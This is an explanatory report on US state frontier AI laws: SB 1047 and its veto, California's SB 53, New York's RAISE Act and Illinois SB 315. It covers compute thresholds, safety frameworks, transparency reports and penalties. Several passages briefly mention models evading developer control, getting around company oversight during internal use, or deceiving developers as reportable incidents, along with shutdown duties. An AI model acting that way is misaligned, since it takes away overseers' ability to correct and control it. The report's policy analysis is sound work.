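# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: frontier AI transparency laws after SB 1047

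## Frontier AI laws: the basic terms and the order of events

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Three American states have one: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. These laws don't cover everyday harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, though other laws may.

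Congress has passed no equivalent. California tried first with Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. How much the successful bills gave up is harder to say, because it depends on which companies each law covers and what kind of obligation it contains.

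### What a frontier model is

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which defines a foundation model as an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters (the "weights") to improve its outputs. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. At its theoretical peak, a computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, the size that triggered reporting to the government under a 2023 federal order, would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half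 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their peak, so the job would take longer. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses after the first training run for fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which are hard to define in a statute. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, explains that AI has advanced mostly by scaling up the resources used in training, so the frontier models at any moment are generally those that required the most compute. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, also treats compute as a useful proxy because it correlates with higher scores on standard tests. Compute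 is also practical to use because a company can work out its compute budget before training starts, whereas it learns what the model can do only by testing it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), and CSIS traces the high thresholds in the state bills back to that order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number stayed in the state bills. In 2023 the threshold was just beyond the state of the art. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The first model it places above 10^26 is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

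A fixed compute threshold has two opposite weaknesses, and critics of SB 1047 pointed to both, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). One is that it can end up catching routine models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows roughly fivefold each year. In May 2025 it projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. These projections count only new training runs, so a regulator that treated each fine-tuned variant as a separate model would count more.

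The other weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it misses capable models that needed less compute. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which pools results from many tests, gives 150 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, and 147 to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that training took just under 10^25 operations for the DeepSeek model and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, or about fifty times as many. Only Grok 4 is a frontier model in the legal sense. Improvements in training methods during the nine months between the two releases explain part of the difference. Critics object that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, while the threshold in the law does not change.

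SB 53 deals with this in two ways. First, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. Second, the law distinguishes developers by revenue. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework (a written account of how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk), apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with a huge training run but little revenue would have much lighter duties.

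### Five kinds of legal tool

The American bills have drawn on five kinds of obligation, and the easiest way to compare the laws is to check which of the five each one contains.

- Disclosure makes a company tell the public or the state something: under SB 53 a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model.
- A duty to follow one's own procedures turns a company's written plan into a legal obligation: SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the safety framework that it wrote and published.
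- A substantive safety standard is a rule about safety that the state writes itself: SB 1047 would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models.
- A ban on release keeps a product off the market: the RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
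- Liability for harm makes a company answer for damage after the fact: SB 1047 would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms".

When a law requires a company to follow its own procedures, the company decides how strict the rule is. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present this as a strength of SB 53 because companies can fill in the requirements as they work out what good practice is. But a company that promises little has few commitments it could break. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of the leading developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that their published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides.

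Fines and audits are ways to enforce a law's duties, so they don't count as a sixth and seventh kind of tool. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company pays for breaking one of the law's duties, whether or not anyone was harmed. Liability for harm differs because the claim is based on the damage itself. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a developer does what its framework promises, which helps enforce the second tool. Illinois was the first state to require such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

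### How a bill becomes law in California and New York

In both states, a bill goes through committees and then needs a majority in each house of the legislature. The governor then signs or vetoes it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but rarely does. The states differ in when the governor negotiates over a bill.

SB 53 shows how a bill becomes law in California. Wiener introduced it in January 2025 and in July proposed the transparency requirements that became its core. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 and the Assembly's privacy committee passed it 10 to 0 before amendments of 5 September narrowed it in more than a dozen places to meet objections. The committee took it up again on 11 September. According to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex (2025), the bill was "enrolled" on 13 September, meaning it was put into the final text that goes to the governor.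 On 29 September Newsom signed it and it was "chaptered", meaning it received its number among the year's statutes. Any concession to the governor or to industry had to be in the text before the last vote. After a veto, the sponsor has to start again with a new bill, as Wiener did after SB 1047.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate with legislative leaders and the sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Such changes are customarily made through a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill as it stands after legislators agree to soon pass a second bill changing it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how Hochul made her signature conditional on such an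 agreement and attached an approval memo with her objections. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, the legislature finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

From December 2025 to March 2026, New York had a statute that lawmakers had already agreed to replace. It defined the covered companies by what they had spent on computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a guide for companies from early January, instead described the agreed version, which used the $500 million revenue test. The condition on the governor's signature was political, so the first act would have stood if the legislature had failed to pass the second bill. Because the RAISE Act exists as the bill of June 2025, the identical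 act of December, and the amended act of March 2026, a description of it can be accurate for its date and still wrong about the law that companies will have to obey.

### Timeline

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes its Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which model providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
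- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment that rewrites the RAISE Act.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315.
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect.

The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its state disclosure requirement and whistleblower provisions apply from January 2027, and its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits apply from 1 January 2028.

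### Which companies the laws cover

As of December 2026 only SB 53 is in force, and its heaviest duties almost certainly apply to five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The list can't be fully confirmed because SB 53 sets up no public register of covered companies and developers seldom publish their training compute. The $500 million revenue test is easy to check from outside. Google and Meta take in that much within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had billions in revenue in 2025. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

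Public evidence on which models meet the compute test is limited. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models has 33 above the European threshold of 10^25 but only two above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch marks the Claude figure as speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as 5 × 10^25, which would be below the 10^26 threshold. It has since added Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25, which is also speculative and below 10^26, although Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that October that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above that threshold. Epoch's table gives no compute figure for the main models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

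When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error large enough to move GPT-5 across the threshold. Growth in compute is the stronger argument for counting all five companies. If the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year, a successor to GPT-5 one year later would take around 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the legal minimum, even if Epoch's low estimate for GPT-5 is right.

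The companies' own conduct also suggests this. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, considers itself one of the frontier developers that the law addresses. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that the same five developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. However, a company can have a framework without being covered by the laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published safety policies as of December 2025. The other seven are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Many of the twelve published their policies under voluntary commitments that predate the state laws. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA easily pass the revenue test, but it is not publicly settled whether any of them has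 trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

All the Chinese models for which Epoch has compute estimates so far fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at just under 10^25 operations, used about a tenth of the compute that would make it a frontier model.

The amended RAISE Act will soon require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This will remove some of the guesswork about which companies the law covers, because the office will have a list of those that consider themselves covered.

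## SB 1047, its veto and the expert report that followed

SB 1047 combined all five kinds of legal tool, from disclosure to liability for harm. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024. The Senate passed it the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was milder than the version critics first attacked, because Wiener had accepted many amendments in mid-August.

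### Which models and harms the bill covered

The bill used the term "covered model" for roughly what later laws call a frontier model, and set two tests. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the developer had to reasonably assess the cost of that computing at more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised the money for such a training run would have had the same duties as Google.

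SB 1047's cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the market price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the effective threshold would double. The cost test, which SB 53 lacks, partly addresses the worry that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover routine models.

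From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would also have updated both compute thresholds each year by regulation, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

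Most duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covered copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried the bill's supporters.

The duties were aimed at "critical harm", which meant one of the following:

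- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

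### What developers had to do

The central duty on developers was to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, under which a company that takes the precautions a careful company would take is not at fault, even if harm follows. To decide whether a developer had met this standard, a court would have considered the quality of its safety and security protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

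SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a safety framework, which the bill called a protocol, before it started training a model. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications of the model, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The company would then have had to implement the protocol as written, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

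The bill also required developers to have cybersecurity good enough to protect a model against sophisticated attackers before they began training it. They also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and stopping every copy of the model they controlled. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer judged the risk itself and did not need official approval for a release, but the attorney general could challenge its judgment in court.

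Several other duties gave outsiders a way to check on the company:

- From 1 January 2026, developers had to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with all of these duties, and publish a redacted version of the report.
- A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general, the first within 30 days of a model's release.
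- Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.
- Developers could not stop or punish employees, including contractors and some unpaid advisers, who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The protection applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill and the company had broken no law.

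SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

### Penalties and court orders

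The attorney general was mainly responsible for enforcement, although an employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could also ask a court for a temporary order. The remedies the attorney general could seek depended on who had broken the rules and whether anyone was in danger.

| Who broke the rules | What the attorney general could seek | Was harm or imminent danger necessary? |
|---|---|---|
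| Developer, first violation | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute | Yes |
| Developer, later violations | Up to 30% of that cost | Yes |
| Cluster operator | Up to $50,000, then $100,000, and at most $10 million for related violations | No |
| Anyone subject to the bill | A court order (injunction) | No |

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a model with $100 million in training compute would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The attorney general could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

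A developer could have faced a percentage penalty if its violation caused any death, bodily injury, property damage or theft on or after 1 January 2026, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The harm did not have to qualify as critical harm. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol would not have faced a percentage penalty, but a court could have ordered it to publish.

The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that Wiener limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk because of concerns about premature enforcement. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. The amended bill kept the power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, which became one of the main remaining objections from Anthropic, a sympathetic critic of the bill.

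### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are Turing Award-winning computer scientists, Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell is an AI researcher. They stressed that the bill had no licensing system and did not impose strict liability, under which a company would have to pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. Some AI industry employees also backed the bill. Jan Leike, a former safety lead at OpenAI, and xAI's head of legal signed a letter of support in September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

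Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) lists the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the critics, along with the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Politicians who opposed the bill included San Francisco congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the city's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats like Wiener and Newsom.

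OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that the bill would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI's letter mentions the protocols and the new board only to object that a state would be in charge of them. Bengio and colleagues had already responded to the threat to leave, arguing that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company could escape it only by giving up the Californian market.

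A deeper disagreement was about whether the state should act before the feared harms had occurred. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which seven other industry groups and think tanks co-signed, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. The signatories wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. Bengio and colleagues conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks probable enough to justify testing and precautions. Punishment is also a weak deterrent against someone willing to use a biological weapon, which is a good reason to put some duties on the company that supplies the model.

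The NetChoice letter is less convincing on the details. Its signatories complained that the "average market price" of cloud computing is hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own rates, and that this would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". The complaint about prices is fair, but under the bill developers assessed the cost themselves, their assessment only had to be reasonable, and the agency could change only the compute thresholds.

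The Democratic representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the most substantial case against the amended bill. They wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations it depended on were still underdeveloped, so there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. They also expected it to discourage developers from releasing models openly, and the bill's text supports them on this point. Developers had to consider the risk from derivatives as well as from the original model, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over what others turn it into. That developer would have had a harder time showing that no unreasonable risk remained than one that kept its weights private. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements.

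In a letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Its main worries were the injunction power and the audits. Auditors would have to measure compliance with a vague duty of reasonable care under rules the state had yet to write. But Anthropic also warned against settling for transparency alone, which would let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes.

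### Newsom's reasons

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with its supporters that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's view that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

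Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He described the bill's scope accurately. It excluded a model that cost $20 million to train, however capable, and the agency could not bring that model in because the $100 million minimum was in the statute. His objection is an argument for a broader bill, but most of the bill's opponents wanted a narrower one or none. SB 53 has the same gap because it also relies on a compute threshold.

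Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The duties did depend on the model and not on its use, but they fell on the developer, who would have had to write a protocol and test the model for critical harm. Neither job would have grown when a customer added a basic function, and a business that used a covered model to answer customer emails would have had no duties under the bill. A test based on the setting would also work badly for the harms in question, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, which nobody would classify as a high-risk deployment.

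Newsom's strongest point was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wrote that California should not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and the legislature offered no such analysis. Its findings assert only that future AI may have the potential to help create weapons of mass destruction, and the bill does not explain why it set its thresholds at 10^26 operations or $100 million. The objection overlaps with Lofgren and Eshoo's concern about immature testing methods. However, the bill required the agency to consider scientific literature and the models already identified as dangerous when it updated the thresholds. Newsom also praised the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, was preparing, and SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's audit rules to be consistent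 with it.

**Newsom called it critical that the law keep pace with the technology.** SB 1047 is strongest on this point, because its compute thresholds and the state's guidance would have changed every year, and each company would have written and revised its own protocol. Only new legislation could have changed the definition of critical harm, the dollar floors and the list of duties. SB 53 is less flexible on compute, because only the legislature can change its threshold.

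Newsom also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but he did not estimate the cost of compliance or say which provisions would curtail it. He did not criticise the audits, the shutdown requirement, the release ban or the penalties, so anyone drafting a replacement had little indication of which of these he would accept.

thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a blogger who supported the bill, answered the message almost line by line and summed up most of its safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That understates the bill, which also contained a release ban and a duty of care that a company could breach while following its own policy to the letter. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

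### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a critic of SB 1047. The group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions on it and issued the final version in June. The report sets out principles and contains no draft law. Its guiding phrase is "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on companies' expertise because they know the most about their own models, but outsiders need ways to check the companies' claims.

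The group made four main recommendations.

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose more about how they obtain training data, how they manage safety and security, how they test models before release and how people then use those models. Disclosure should usually go to the public, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to identify a harm.
- **Third-party evaluation.** Independent researchers should be able to test models without the threat of legal action or a ban from the company's service. The group supported a "safe harbor" that would protect them, an idea that more than 350 researchers and advocates had endorsed in March 2024.
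- **Whistleblower protection.** Lawmakers should consider protecting people who report serious risks even if the company has broken no law, and should decide whether to include contractors.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report harmful events to the government, and users should be able to do so voluntarily. The group advised starting with a narrow definition of what to report, since too many reports can bury the important ones.

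SB 1047 had included some version of all four, although its audits checked a company's compliance, while the group was mostly interested in tests of the models themselves. The group did not recommend a release ban, a shutdown requirement or new liability for harm.

#### The evidence behind the recommendations

The case for transparency had the most direct evidence. The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about efforts to reduce them, and 15% for information about a model's effects after release. These figures show that companies disclosed little, but not that disclosing more makes a model safer, and the group acknowledged that the effects of transparency are hard to measure.

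The group relied mostly on developers' own tests for evidence of the dangers. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI expected its models to be able to help novices create known biological threats in the near future. The group concluded that the evidence for weapons risks and for loss of control had grown since its March draft. It still described the overall evidence as inconclusive, and it wanted others to verify the claims of the same companies that had reported these results.

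It drew the rest of its argument from history. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly casting doubt on them. Energy companies did much the same with climate change. One group of projections by ExxonMobil's researchers was 63% to 83% accurate, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. The group also took from the early internet the lesson that security is hard to add later. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them.

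Some commenters on the draft objected that the comparison with tobacco was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks. The group answered that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. A better reply is that the tobacco case is about who controls the information. Cigarette packs carried a mandatory warning from 1966, but the industry kept distorting the evidence for decades. The history of tobacco is therefore a stronger argument for independent verification than for company disclosure.

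The group also argued that sound policy on theoretical harms can draw on modelling, simulation and scientific reasoning as well as on harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. This weakens the NetChoice letter's case against the bill, which rested partly on the lack of any real-world example of AI misuse causing mass casualties. It also provides a practical answer to Newsom's demand for evidence, because where evidence is thin, the state can begin with rules that produce more of it, such as disclosure and incident reports.

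The group was closer to the veto message on thresholds. It advised lawmakers not to rely on training compute alone, and to use it at most as an easily applied first filter for companies that might need closer scrutiny. It also warned against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models, but accepted that exempting small businesses makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. The legislature did not follow the advice on compute. In SB 53, training compute alone still separates a frontier model from any other foundation model.

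## What California's SB 53 requires and what was cut from it

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned much of the working group's advice into law. Newsom's signing statement presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The statute (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) uses two of the five kinds of legal tool, disclosure and the duty to follow one's own procedures. It sets no state-written safety standard, does not ban the release of a dangerous model and creates no new liability for harm.

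Large frontier developers carry most of the duties. Apart from following rules that protect employees who raise concerns, other frontier developers only have to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it prominently on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

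1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
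6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from insiders and outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

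The thresholds in the second item are the core of most existing frameworks. A company might decide that a model able to give novices real help with a known pathogen needs stronger safeguards before release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pressed for this item in July 2025. Its 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), argued that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold to check the company's claims about it.

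SB 53 lists the topics a company must address but lets the company decide what to say about them. Under the fifth item, a company could write that it rarely uses outside assessors and still cover the topic. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said developers must explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Once the framework is public, however, the company has to follow it. Suppose a framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. Under SB 53, the company has broken state law as well as its own promise, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

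The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can also rewrite the framework at any time, and the act does not stop the company from weakening it. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and during that time the framework it follows could differ from the one on its website. No official approves the change or judges the justification, so the main check is that journalists, researchers and competitors can compare the two versions.

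### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page, and none of it shows whether the model is dangerous.

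A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model

Developers can put all of this in a larger document, such as a system card, the technical report that many of them already publish with a new model. For companies that write detailed system cards, the requirement mostly makes their existing practice mandatory. Anthropic made this point in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, and argued that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. On that view, SB 53 is valuable mainly because it prevents such cutbacks, and judging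 it by how much new information appeared in its first year would miss most of the benefit.

A company can publish its transparency report at the same moment as the model, so outsiders learn about the risks when the public gets access and have no time to object beforehand. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report for it.

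### Summaries of risk from internal use

The act covers unreleased models through separate, confidential reports. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. Internal use includes having a model write the company's code or run its experiments. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and sends to Cal OES in writing.

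Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure online portal for these summaries and incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act.

The public therefore receives nothing through this channel, and Cal OES receives a summary written by the company, with no power under the act to demand the full assessment. The act requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does little assessment has little to report, although its framework must still describe how it approaches the risk.

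The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to this. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces, they called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could break into the state's files. The security concern is fair because a single office will hold information about the weaknesses of several companies' unreleased models. The complaint about frequency is weaker because a company can choose another reasonable schedule.

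### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it implements and complies with its framework. The ban also covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, so a misleading claim in a blog post or an interview could break it.

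The act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This would protect a developer that reported, after careful tests, that its model gave no help with weapons, even if someone later showed that the tests had missed something. It would not protect a developer that announced a test it had never run.

Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) includes an argument from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that even the descriptions could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities.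 The law mostly avoids this problem by not requiring companies to describe more than the reason for secrecy allows.

A bigger weakness is that the company decides what to redact. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full safety framework on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to see what a company had removed.

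### Incident reports

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. In outline, these are events in which a model causes serious harm or deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. There are two deadlines, both of which start when the developer discovers the incident:

- The developer must report every critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days.
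- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

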